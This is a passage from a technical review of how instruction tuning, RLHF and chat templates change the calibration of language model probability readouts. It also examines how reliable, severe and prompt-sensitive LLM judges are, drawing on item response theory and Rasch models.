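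Averaging over formats does not remove a bias that all the formats share. Kishore built a preference for longer responses into the simulated models' ratings. Averaging over prompts and models gave high reliability and good agreement with the simulated human ratings, but for each standard deviation of length, scores still rose 0.23 points more than the human ratings did. In the variance formula, a shared preference like this counts as part of the real differences between items.

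Averaging also doesn't help when formats measure different constructs. Suppose a researcher asks a model which answer is true in one prompt and which answer most people would give in another. A well-informed model should answer the two prompts differently when the question involves a common misconception, and the average of the two readouts measures neither its knowledge of the fact nor its knowledge of public opinion. Kishore therefore treats a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a different instrument, which a researcher should exclude before averaging.

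The same limit applies to the usual comparison of a base model in plain text with a tuned model in chat format. Averaging each model's score over ten prompts makes it less dependent on a particular wording. But the chat template is in all ten of the tuned model's prompts and none of the base model's, so any effect it has remains in the difference between the two averages.

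## How instruction tuning and the chat template change calibration

If a probability readout is well calibrated, 80% of the answers with a readout of 0.8 are correct. Many studies compare the calibration of base and instruction-tuned models, and a recent one also separates the effect of tuning from that of the chat template. Their results are relevant to whether readouts from the two kinds of model are on the same scale, but a readout can have either calibration or measurement invariance without the other.

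### Two measures of calibration

For N predictions sorted into M bins by confidence, expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, and acc and conf are their accuracy and average confidence. With f for the predicted probability and o for the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the Brier score is

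$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (f_i - o_i)^2$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to 50 of its answers, of which 30 are right, and 0.9 to the other 50, of which 45 are right. The table compares this readout with two others for the same answers. In the AUC column, ties between a right and a wrong answer count as half.

| Readout | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
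|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 or 0.90 | 0 | 0.165 | 0.70 |
| Log-odds multiplied by 2.5 (0.73 or 0.996) | 0.115 | 0.179 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 for every question | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 |

Multiplying the log-odds worsens calibration but keeps the questions in the same order. The constant readout is perfectly calibrated but contains no information about which answers are right. If the first and third rows came from two prompt formats, both would be calibrated but would still disagree about individual questions.

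In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training lowered an agent's average confidence from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163. Only 5.7% of the agent's steps succeeded, and much of the improvement in ECE and Brier score came from learning this base rate. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, prefer the Brier score to ECE because only the true probabilities minimise its expected value. They also warn that ECE depends on the choice of bins. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each bin, while most later studies use bins of equal width, so their ECE values are hard to compare.

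### Early results on tuned models

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found that their base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, while versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) looked badly overconfident. They tried a simple repair called temperature scaling. A model computes its probabilities from scores called logits, and the repair divides every logit z by a constant T first:

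$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_m e^{z_m/T}}$$

Setting T = 2.5 shrinks the log-odds between any two answers to 40% of their former size. This one temperature largely fixed the calibration on three evaluations, which suggests that RLHF had mostly rescaled the log-odds. But a calibration curve averages over many questions, so upward shifts on some can cancel downward shifts on others. Kadavath and colleagues also called their test a quick experiment and warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't fix.

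OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) also showed that the model was less well calibrated after RLHF. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine later model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, attribute more of the miscalibration to instruction tuning than to reinforcement learning. They trained LLaMA-7B on Alpaca, a set of instructions generated by a language model, and on OpenAssistant, a set written by volunteers. Calibration generally worsened, more so with Alpaca and with longer training. Adding RLHF to the Alpaca model did not clearly worsen calibration further.

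This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless. The RLHF stage used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added parameters. LoRA reduced the damage to calibration in the same study's instruction-tuning experiments, so it may have protected the model during RLHF too. The preference rankings also came from GPT-4 instead of people.

But later work supports the narrower claim that a model can become overconcentrated without RLHF. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compares how closely base and tuned models follow a target distribution when they pick answers at random. The tuned models were further from the target than the base models in three families, including Mistral 7B v0.3, whose developers describe supervised tuning but no RLHF. In the OLMo 2 family, the distance grew at every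 stage of post-training.

### What reward training can do to log-odds

Reward training need not act like a temperature, and a short derivation shows why. In RLHF, a model π earns a reward r(y) for a response y and pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the instruction-tuned model from before this stage. For a given prompt, training tries to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\,r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

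The second term, summed over responses, is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much π differs from the reference. A larger β keeps the model closer to it. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities summing to one, gives

$$\log \pi^*(y) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - c$$

where c is the same for every response. Subtracting this expression for response b from the one for response a removes c:

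$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} + \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

The ideal tuned log-odds therefore equal the reference log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β. Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.60 on two questions, and β is 0.1. If the reward is 0.2 higher for the correct answer on the first question, its log-odds rise by 2 and its probability becomes 0.92. If the reward is 0.1 higher for the wrong answer on the second question, the correct answer's log-odds fall by 1 and its probability becomes 0.36. Both questions started with the same readout, so no single temperature could produce both results.

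A single temperature describes the change only if the reward differences are proportional to the reference log-odds. If each difference is 0.15 times the reference log-odds and β is 0.1, every log-odds is multiplied by 1 + 0.15/0.1 = 2.5, and a temperature of 2.5 reverses the change. Raters could produce roughly this pattern if they reward text for being familiar, a tendency that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls typicality bias, because familiar text also tends to have a high reference probability. But raters also reward qualities such as accuracy and politeness, which will shift some items more than others.

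The formula also explains how a small majority among raters can become near-certainty in the model. In reward models, the difference in reward between two responses usually represents the log-odds that a person prefers the first. If 60% of people prefer the first, the difference is 0.41. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, the ideal tuned model gives the first a probability of 0.98. Without the KL penalty, all the probability goes to the response with the highest reward, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) discusses as preference collapse. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proposes to prevent this by splitting the KL penalty in two, so that developers can control the spread of responses separately from their closeness to the reference model.

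The rewards apply to whole responses, but many readouts use only the first token's probability. That probability is the sum over all responses that begin with the token, so how training changes it depends on the rewards for all of them. If raters dislike replies that open with a bare option letter, and the dislike is equal for all four letters, training lowers the letters' total probability but leaves the log-odds between them unchanged.

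Real training may not reach this optimum. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) separates the effect of the objective from errors due to limited data, limited model capacity and imperfect optimisation. The formula also leaves out the earlier step from base model to reference model, and it applies to the prompts used in training, which normally have a chat template. How far the same shift carries over to plain text has to be measured.

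### Separating tuning from the template

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested tuning and the template separately. It compared six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU questions in three conditions: the base model in plain text, the tuned model in the same plain text, and the tuned model in its chat template. In the template, the assistant's turn started with "Answer:", so the readout came after the same word each time. The table gives the ECE of the option-letter probabilities, in percentage points.

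| Model | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

On average, instruction tuning raised ECE by 13.1 points and the chat template added another 2.7. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with tuning and by 1.1 with the template. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that tuning is the main cause of miscalibration. This clearly holds for Qwen and Gemma, but the two smallest models in those families account for most of the average increase in ECE from tuning. In the Llama models, the template had about as large an effect as tuning. The template raised ECE by 4.9 points in the 8B model and 2.9 in the 70B model, while tuning raised it by 5.1 and 2.2.

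The experiment has some limitations. The instruction changed slightly with the template, from "The following is a multiple-choice question" to "Answer the following multiple-choice question". The researchers did not run the base models in the template, so the experiment lacks one cell of the crossed design described earlier. Fifteen of the 18 accuracies they report are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests that they used only 285 questions. If so, a difference of two or three points in one model could be noise, although ECE rose with the template in all six models.

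The scoring is also unclear. The paper describes scoring all four options of every question, but some of its reported errors are too large for that method. Gemma 3 4B answered 58% of questions correctly with its chat template, so its Brier score could be at most about 0.36 if all four options were scored, but the paper reports 0.42. The reported figures look more like scores for the chosen answer alone. This affects comparisons with other studies more than comparisons between the paper's three conditions.

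### The effect of the template depends on the readout

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then repeated the comparison with P(True), the probability the model assigns to the word "true". They proposed each of a question's four options, so three quarters of the proposed answers were wrong. The ECEs below are in percentage points. In the last two columns, the proposed answer appears in either the assistant's turn or the user's.

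| Model | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Template, assistant's turn | Template, user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.1 | 28.0 | 23.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.7 | 7.4 | 11.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 22.7 | 21.4 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 13.3 | 23.4 | 19.4 | 14.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.1 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 40.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 31.8 | 19.2 |

Tuning again raised ECE in every model. Compared with plain text, the chat template lowered ECE in three models and raised it in the other three when the answer was in the assistant's turn, but lowered it in all six when the answer was in the user's turn. So chat templates do not generally harm calibration for this readout. Correcting for the template's effect requires measuring it separately for each readout.

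ECE can be misleading on its own, as it is for Gemma 3 4B. The base model had an ECE of only 2.1 points, but its Brier score was 0.188, the same as for a constant probability of 0.25, so its readout may have contained almost no information about which answers were right. After tuning, the model's errors approached those of a model that calls every answer true, which would have an ECE of 75 points. The large rise in ECE may therefore reflect little loss of knowledge.

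### The same answer in the assistant's turn and the user's turn

The last two columns come from the study's main experiment, which kept the weights, question and proposed answer the same and changed who appeared to have given the answer. For all six models, P(True) was higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, by 7.0 to 31.2 percentage points and by 15.8 on average. The average rise was 18.1 points when the models instead stated their confidence as a percentage, and 26.8 points when they chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high".

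P(True) also rose on maths problems, on questions about common misconceptions and on MMLU questions without listed options. In GPT-5.2, it rose by 7.6 points.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had reason to give. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers. The term "ownership" could mislead, because the researchers inserted all the answers, including the wrong ones. In the prompts for stated confidence, they also changed "your answer" to "the answer" when they moved it to the user's turn, so the wording could account for part of the larger effects on stated confidence.

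Only one of a question's four options can be correct, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the sum averaged over the models was between 198% and 315% when the answer was in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% when it was in the user's turn. The weights were the same in both cases, so the higher confidence in the assistant's turn is a failure of invariance between two prompts in the same chat format.

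ECE can stay almost the same when the readout shifts. In Qwen3 4B, the average P(True) was 16.4 points higher in the assistant's turn, but ECE was only 0.2 points higher. This is possible if the readouts go from underconfident to overconfident. For example, when 60% of a group of answers are right, readouts of 0.5 and 0.7 both have an error of 0.1. Equal ECE in two formats is therefore not evidence that their readouts are on the same scale.

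The researchers recommend putting a model's answer in the user's turn before asking about it, which is easy to do and lowered the average ECE of P(True) from 28.8 to 19.0 points. But most of the proposed answers were wrong and most models were overconfident, so any change that lowered confidence on every answer would have reduced ECE. Putting the answer in the user's turn may work like the constant shift that *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) uses to correct average confidence, which doesn't make a model better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

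In a scatter plot of all six models' answers, confidence in some wrong answers rose from near zero in the user's turn to as high as 60% in the assistant's turn. That could mean the shift differs between items, but differences between the models could produce the same pattern.

### Causes, repairs and what they imply about the construct

One proposed cause is a bias in the reward model. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores to responses and found that reward models gave higher rewards to versions with higher confidence scores, even when the response was identical. After training on such rewards, models stated higher confidence and had a higher ECE and a lower AUC than before.

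To correct the reward bias, Leng and colleagues tried training the reward model to prefer high confidence only on good responses, and separately tried adjusting the rewards during reinforcement learning. Both methods lowered ECE and raised AUC compared with ordinary training. A change of scale alone could not raise AUC, so the bias must have damaged the order of the scores as well as their level. However, the models wrote these confidence scores in their responses, and token probabilities may behave differently.

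Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, blame preference collapse for poor calibration. They argue that a model trained to favour one response over another also learns to favour one option on multiple-choice questions, whether or not it is right. They compared two repairs, scaling by a single temperature and further training on 3,000 labelled questions. Each cell below gives the ECE of the chosen answer, in percentage points, for the original tuned model, with the temperature, and after the further training, in that order. They fitted both repairs to questions like those in the middle column and then applied them to ARC-Challenge.

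| Model | Similar questions | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 19.5, 11.3, 2.4 | 12.1, 6.8, 6.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2, 6.0, 3.8 | 8.5, 2.2, 3.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6, 6.7, 5.4 | 13.3, 11.6, 2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1, 8.0, 6.5 | 13.2, 9.9, 4.2 |

A single temperature left an ECE of 6.0 to 11.3 points even on similar questions. It would have brought ECE close to zero if tuning had only multiplied the log-odds of a well-calibrated model by a constant. On ARC-Challenge, it removed 74% of the error in Vicuna but only 12% in OLMo 2. Rescaling therefore explains part of the miscalibration in these models, and the rest is either a more complicated change or an error that the base model already had. Xiao and colleagues chose these four models because they were poorly calibrated, so a temperature might work better on typical ones. *Depth or Description?* (Sengupta, 2026) found that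 fitted temperatures improved the token probabilities of individual models on known facts, but not the pooled probabilities of four models.

Further training gave the lowest ECE in most cases, but it is weaker evidence of what the readout originally measured, because the labelled questions teach the model facts as well as better confidence. A version of the method that also trained on the text of the questions raised the Llama model's accuracy from 62% to 83%. Low ECE after such training shows that a tuned model can learn to give a calibrated readout, but it doesn't show that the model has returned to the base model's scale.

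Label smoothing acts earlier, during instruction tuning. Ordinary training sets a target probability of 1 for the next token in the example. No finite logits can reach that target, so training keeps pushing them further apart. Label smoothing takes a small share of the target, such as 0.1, and spreads it evenly over all the possible tokens. With four possible tokens, the target for the example's next token would be 0.925.

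Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, trained models with and without label smoothing. On MMLU, after training on the Tulu 3 instructions, smoothing reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama 3 8B from 5.0 to 1.2 points and that of Gemma 2 2B from 34.1 to 2.0. Accuracy changed by half a point or less. The benefit was much smaller in the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3, which Huang and colleagues attribute to these models' combination of a small hidden layer and a large vocabulary.

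These results show that a model can learn to follow instructions without becoming so overconfident. Much of the usual loss of calibration therefore seems to come from the training target, not a loss of knowledge. But the study does not compare the order of the questions before and after tuning.

### Does tuning keep the items in order?

A temperature never changes which option has the highest probability, so it can't change accuracy. In the plain-text comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, tuning raised accuracy in all six models by 0.7 to 7.5 percentage points, so the top answer must have changed on at least that share of the questions. Adding the template to the same tuned weights raised accuracy by 0.1 to 3.2 points, so in some models the template also did more than rescale the log-odds. The true shares of changed answers could be much larger, because answers that became wrong offset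 answers that became right.

*Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps* (2026) defines a correction as order-preserving if it keeps the ranking of the options within each question. Temperature scaling does this, but it can still change which of two questions has the more confident answer.

Suppose one question's options have probabilities of 0.50, 0.49, 0.005 and 0.005, and another's have 0.48, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.17. Doubling all the logits raises the top probability to 0.51 on the first question and 0.72 on the second, so the second now looks more certain. Temperature doesn't change how questions rank by the log-odds between two fixed options, because it divides all of those log-odds by the same number.

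A direct test would give a base model and its tuned version the same items in an identical prompt, then plot the tuned log-odds against the base log-odds. The slope is the change of unit, the intercept is the shift shared by all items, and the scatter is specific to each item. Suppose the line has a slope of 2.5 and an intercept of 0.5. An item with base log-odds of 1 should then have tuned log-odds of 3, or a probability of 0.95. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.3, an item with the same base log-odds that falls one standard deviation below the line has a probability of 0.94, and a single correction works well for most items. If the standard deviation is 2, that probability is 0.73, and the researcher can't infer one model's readout from the other's.

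The closest studies use other measures. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared three ways of further training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data. AUC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.879 after supervised training, 0.809 after reinforcement learning and 0.785 after direct preference optimisation. ECE was 0.034 after supervised training and 0.135 after reinforcement learning. The training method therefore affects how well confidence tracks correctness. But the starting model was already instruction-tuned, and AUC can change because the answers change, even if the model's ranking of facts by confidence stays the same.

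Calibration can also improve while ranking gets worse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning on stated confidence improved ECE and the Brier score but made AUC worse as training went on.

Two other studies compare base models with their tuned versions on the same material. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the stability of propositions that both models in a pair believe. Stability was higher after tuning in 28 of 36 comparisons and lower in some others, and the size of the effect varied considerably between models and subjects. These differences make it hard to justify a single correction for all tuned models.

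*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the prompt format altered a tuned model's labels as much as switching to a neighbouring model did. The researchers ran base and tuned models in a common prompt format to compare them fairly, and had planned to check that each tuned model labelled individual items the same way in this format as in chat. Because the labels changed so much, they dropped that check before seeing the main results and checked the agreement of their overall measurements instead.

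Changes inside the model may explain why tuning might shift some items more than others. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, in the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The heads that retrieve the answer to a question hardly changed with tuning. But the ten strongest heads that carry a claim made in the prompt had more than twice the effect in the tuned model as in the base model (0.116 compared with 0.051). If this pattern is general, tuning could barely change the log-odds for a plain factual question but shift them strongly when the prompt also asserts an answer.

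## Language models as evaluators: does the judge prompt change what is scored?

Researchers and companies use language models as judges to grade essays, summaries and the output of other models. The construct is the quality of the text that a judge's score should reflect, such as fluency or helpfulness. There is usually no answer key, so researchers check judges against people's ratings. If a judge scores the same text differently under two prompts, one prompt may make the judge stricter, which a correction can fix. But changing the prompt may also have changed which quality the judge scores.

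### Three readouts for a judge

The simplest readout is a written score, such as a number from 1 to 5. Another is the expected score, the probability-weighted average of the possible scores. When the prompt shows two texts, labelled A and B, a third readout is the probability that the model picks A.

In this invented example, a judge's probabilities for two summaries have the same most likely score but different averages:

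| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary X | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Summary Y | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |

If the software always picks the most probable token, both summaries score 3, even though their expected scores differ by 1.1 points. If it instead draws one score at random for each summary, X scores higher 70.5% of the time, Y scores higher 2.5% of the time, and they tie otherwise. A prompt that shows both summaries may produce a quite different preference, because the model then reads them together.

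The expected score also loses information. An expected score of 3 can come from a judge that puts all its probability on 3 or from one that splits it evenly between 1 and 5. Averaging also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which may not hold for a particular judge.

Preference readouts have a different weakness. Many judges favour one position, so researchers show each pair in both orders and average the results. If a judge gives position A a probability of 0.9 in both orders, each text averages 0.5. Averaging removes the position bias, but it also shows that the judge didn't distinguish the texts.

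### Prompt versions as test items

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested how stable judges are under small changes to the prompt. They treated each text as a respondent and each version of the prompt as an item. Their graded response model extends the two-parameter model to ordered ratings. The probability that prompt version p gives text j a rating of at least k is

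$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k \mid \theta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_p(\theta_j - b_{pk})}}$$

Here θ is the quality of the text, and a is the version's discrimination. The threshold b is the quality at which a rating of k or more becomes more likely than not. Each version has its own discrimination and thresholds, but all versions share one θ for each text.

Suppose a version of the judge prompt has a discrimination of 2 and thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 5. A text with θ = 0 has probabilities of 0.95, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.05 of getting at least each of these ratings. Its expected rating is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, or 3.0. If another version raises every threshold by 0.5, the expected rating of the same text falls to 2.5.

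Choi and colleagues compared four versions of each prompt: the original, one with misspellings in up to five words, one with three extra line breaks, and one with five words replaced by synonyms, such as "assess" for "evaluate". Seven judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, rated summaries, dialogue, answers to users and generated images. The researchers fitted the statistical model separately for each judge and criterion and calculated two measures of consistency.

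The first measure, C_V, shows whether the four versions group texts equally tightly. For each version, the researchers measured how much θ varied among texts with the same rating, then averaged over ratings. C_V is the standard deviation of these four averages divided by their mean, and values below 0.1 count as acceptable.

The second measure, marginal reliability, shows how precisely the ratings locate the texts:

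$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_j) + E[\sigma_j^2]}$$

The numerator is the variance of the estimated qualities, and σ² is the uncertainty of each estimate. Values above 0.7 count as acceptable.

No judge met both standards on every criterion. On text tasks, C_V was mostly below 0.3, but reliability varied by criterion and was only 0.34 to 0.53 when judges marked whether a line of dialogue was understandable. On image tasks, reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but C_V ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, which suggests strong sensitivity to the prompt.

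These results are compatible because C_V is a ratio of small numbers. Suppose the variance of θ among images with the same rating is 0.02 in three versions and 0.10 in the fourth. The mean and standard deviation of these variances are both 0.04, so C_V is 1.0. But θ has a variance of about 1 across all images, so even the worst version separates good images from bad ones well. The image scale had 11 points, which makes small variances within each rating more likely.

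Choi and colleagues conclude that these judges order images reliably once the prompt is fixed. This conclusion is slightly stronger than ρ supports, because ρ comes from fitting all four versions together. Any bias the versions share, such as scoring bright images higher, also counts as quality and raises ρ.

C_V may also change little when strictness changes. If every threshold rises by the same amount, the average rating falls, but the middle ratings still cover ranges of quality as wide as before.

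The model assumes that all prompt versions measure one shared quality but does not test this, which is its most important limit for comparing prompts. Suppose three versions led a judge to score fluency and the fourth led it to score length. The model would estimate θ mainly from fluency and give the fourth version a low discrimination, as if it were a noisy measure of fluency. A test of the assumption would let each version measure its own quality and estimate how strongly these qualities correlate. It would need several scores per text from each version to separate a real difference from noise.

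The edits were also too small to represent most differences between formats. Choi and colleagues treat a fully reworded or reordered prompt as a new instrument that needs its own consistency check. The judge models gave their ratings as text, so the results don't show how expected scores would change.

In a further test on dialogue, the researchers replaced short definitions of the criteria with detailed ones. GPT-4o's C_V for naturalness fell from 0.28 to 0.10, and to 0.01 when the judge also reasoned before scoring. Reasoning didn't help GPT-4o-mini, whose C_V rose from 0.21 to 0.47. More detail can also change the criterion. The short prompt defined an engaging reply as interesting and not dull, while the detailed one also rewarded useful information. A judge could become more consistent under the detailed prompt because it was scoring something easier to recognise.

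### Severity and the many-facet Rasch model

Examiners who agree on which essays are best may still differ in how generously they mark. Testing researchers call this difference severity and often estimate it with the many-facet Rasch model:

$$\log \frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta_n - d_i - s_j - t_k$$

The left side is the log-odds of a rating of k rather than k − 1. The right side contains the quality θ of text n, the difficulty d of criterion i, the severity s of judge j, and a threshold t for each step of the rating scale. Raising a judge's severity by 1 lowers the log-odds by 1 at every step, for every text and criterion. Unlike the graded response model, this model gives every judge the same discrimination. If it fits the data, adjusting each judge's log-odds by a single number therefore puts the judges on a common scale.

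Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied the model to hate speech. Nine language models rated social media comments on ten items, ranging from disrespect to calls for genocide, that earlier researchers had calibrated with more than 11,000 human raters. A higher rating meant a more hateful comment, so a severe rater needs stronger evidence before calling a comment hateful. All nine language models were less severe than the median human rater.

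Reversing the order of the ten questions made most of the models more severe. The effect was statistically significant for four models, of which GPT-OSS 120B changed the most. Its odds of giving the next higher rating fell by a factor of 1.84, a rise in severity of 0.61. Question order clearly affected the written ratings, but the analysis estimated one severity for each order, so it doesn't show whether all ten items shifted equally.

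A larger study, Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), measured how severely LLM judges grade essays. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Twelve judges graded 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. Despite this 219-point gap, the judges' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56.

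Trained human raters differ far less than the judges do. On four sets of English essays, the average marks of the two human raters differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33%. Part of that gap arises because the range across 11 judges will usually be larger than the difference between two people. When Sunkavalli compared standard deviations instead, the judges still varied about 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters.

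New versions of a model also changed the marks. These are the changes in average score on the Brazilian essays:

| Change of version | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would produce. Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would shift while agreement with people stayed the same, but agreement also changed in four of the five cases. Agreement was measured with weighted kappa, which partly depends on severity. Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.25, but the correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53. The newer version was much harsher but ranked the essays about as well. The judges ran on a hosted platform, so changes in the serving software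 could have contributed to these differences.

Rewording the grading instructions also affected severity. Paraphrasing the Portuguese instructions largely preserved the order of the judges from lenient to severe, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.89. Paraphrasing the English instructions gave a correlation of only 0.56, so about 12 of the 55 pairs of judges swapped order. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate scores made some judges more severe and others more lenient. A correction estimated for a judge under one prompt may therefore be wrong under another.

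### When several scores reflect one impression

When a judge scores a text on several criteria, an overall impression of the text may influence every score, an effect known as halo. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between a judge's scores on different criteria after accounting for the essay's quality and the judge's severity.

The planned comparison suggested that the judges showed more halo than trained people, averaging 0.26 against 0.15. But the judges had graded Brazilian essays and the people had graded English ones. When Sunkavalli compared them on the same English essays, the judges showed less halo. On one set of essays, the judges' median was 0.19 and the human values were 0.36 and 0.47. On another, the judges' median was 0.37 and the human values were 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved because the human values also depended heavily on which raters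 the analysis included.

The prompt clearly affected halo, however. Across six cheaper judges, asking about each criterion in a separate prompt reduced the median from 0.31 to 0.16. This changes how the scores relate to one another, which adjusting their averages could not do. In measurement invariance terms, it suggests that the loadings or the number of constructs differ. Average severity may not reveal such a change. Sachdeva and Boudol found that severity was mostly similar whether models rated the ten hate-speech items together or one at a time, but the relationships between the items could still have changed.

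### Changing one word of the question

A single word in the prompt can determine whether a judge works at all. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) used models from each stage of training in two 7-billion-parameter families to judge short stories. They read the probabilities of the letters A and B with each pair of stories shown in both orders. As a basic check, they paired each story with a copy of itself with the words shuffled. The table shows how often each judge preferred the intact story when the prompt asked which was "more creative" or which was "better".

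| Judge | "More creative" | "Better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, instruction-tuned | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, after preference training | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2, final | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, instruction-tuned | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after preference training | 40% | 98% |

Both base models passed the check with either word, but every trained model failed it with "creative". The trained OLMo-2 judges mostly chose position A in both orders, so their readouts contained little information about the stories. The instruction-tuned Zephyr judge chose the scrambled text 87% of the time, yet it put 99% of its probability on the two answer letters, so the problem could not be detected from a low answer mass. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that this judge treated "creative" as "unusual".

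They also tested the two instruction-tuned judges inside their chat templates. With "creative" in the prompt, the OLMo-2 judge went from 47% to 40% and the Zephyr judge from 13% to 7%. With "better", OLMo-2 rose from 97% to 100% and Zephyr stayed at 88%. The choice of word therefore mattered far more than the template. Scrambled text is an easy case, though, and a template could still shift close decisions between two real stories.

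Changing the prompt's wording can also change which judge looks best. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) used three prompts to compare how judges predicted people's preferences in several languages. The same judge ranked first under all three prompts in only 4 of 35 combinations of language and criterion. Some of these changes may have occurred because the judges were similar in quality.

The size of a format effect can be judged by comparing it with the effect of deliberately changing the criterion. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) has a suitable design because it keeps the responses fixed and crosses different judging criteria with other changes to the instructions. If a new layout moved the scores of the same texts as much as a new criterion did, it would be hard to call the two layouts equivalent. The study also shows how difficult it is to change one thing at a time, since its verdict-only prompt also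 drops the instructions to write a reference answer and check for errors.

### Base models as judges

A base model can act as a judge if the researcher reads its probabilities instead of asking for a reply. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* compared seven base models with their tuned versions on more than a thousand criteria, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. Each model answered YES or NO after the same plain-text introduction, with six worked examples of unrelated rules. The researchers scored each judge by how well its labels agreed with the consensus of a panel of tuned models.

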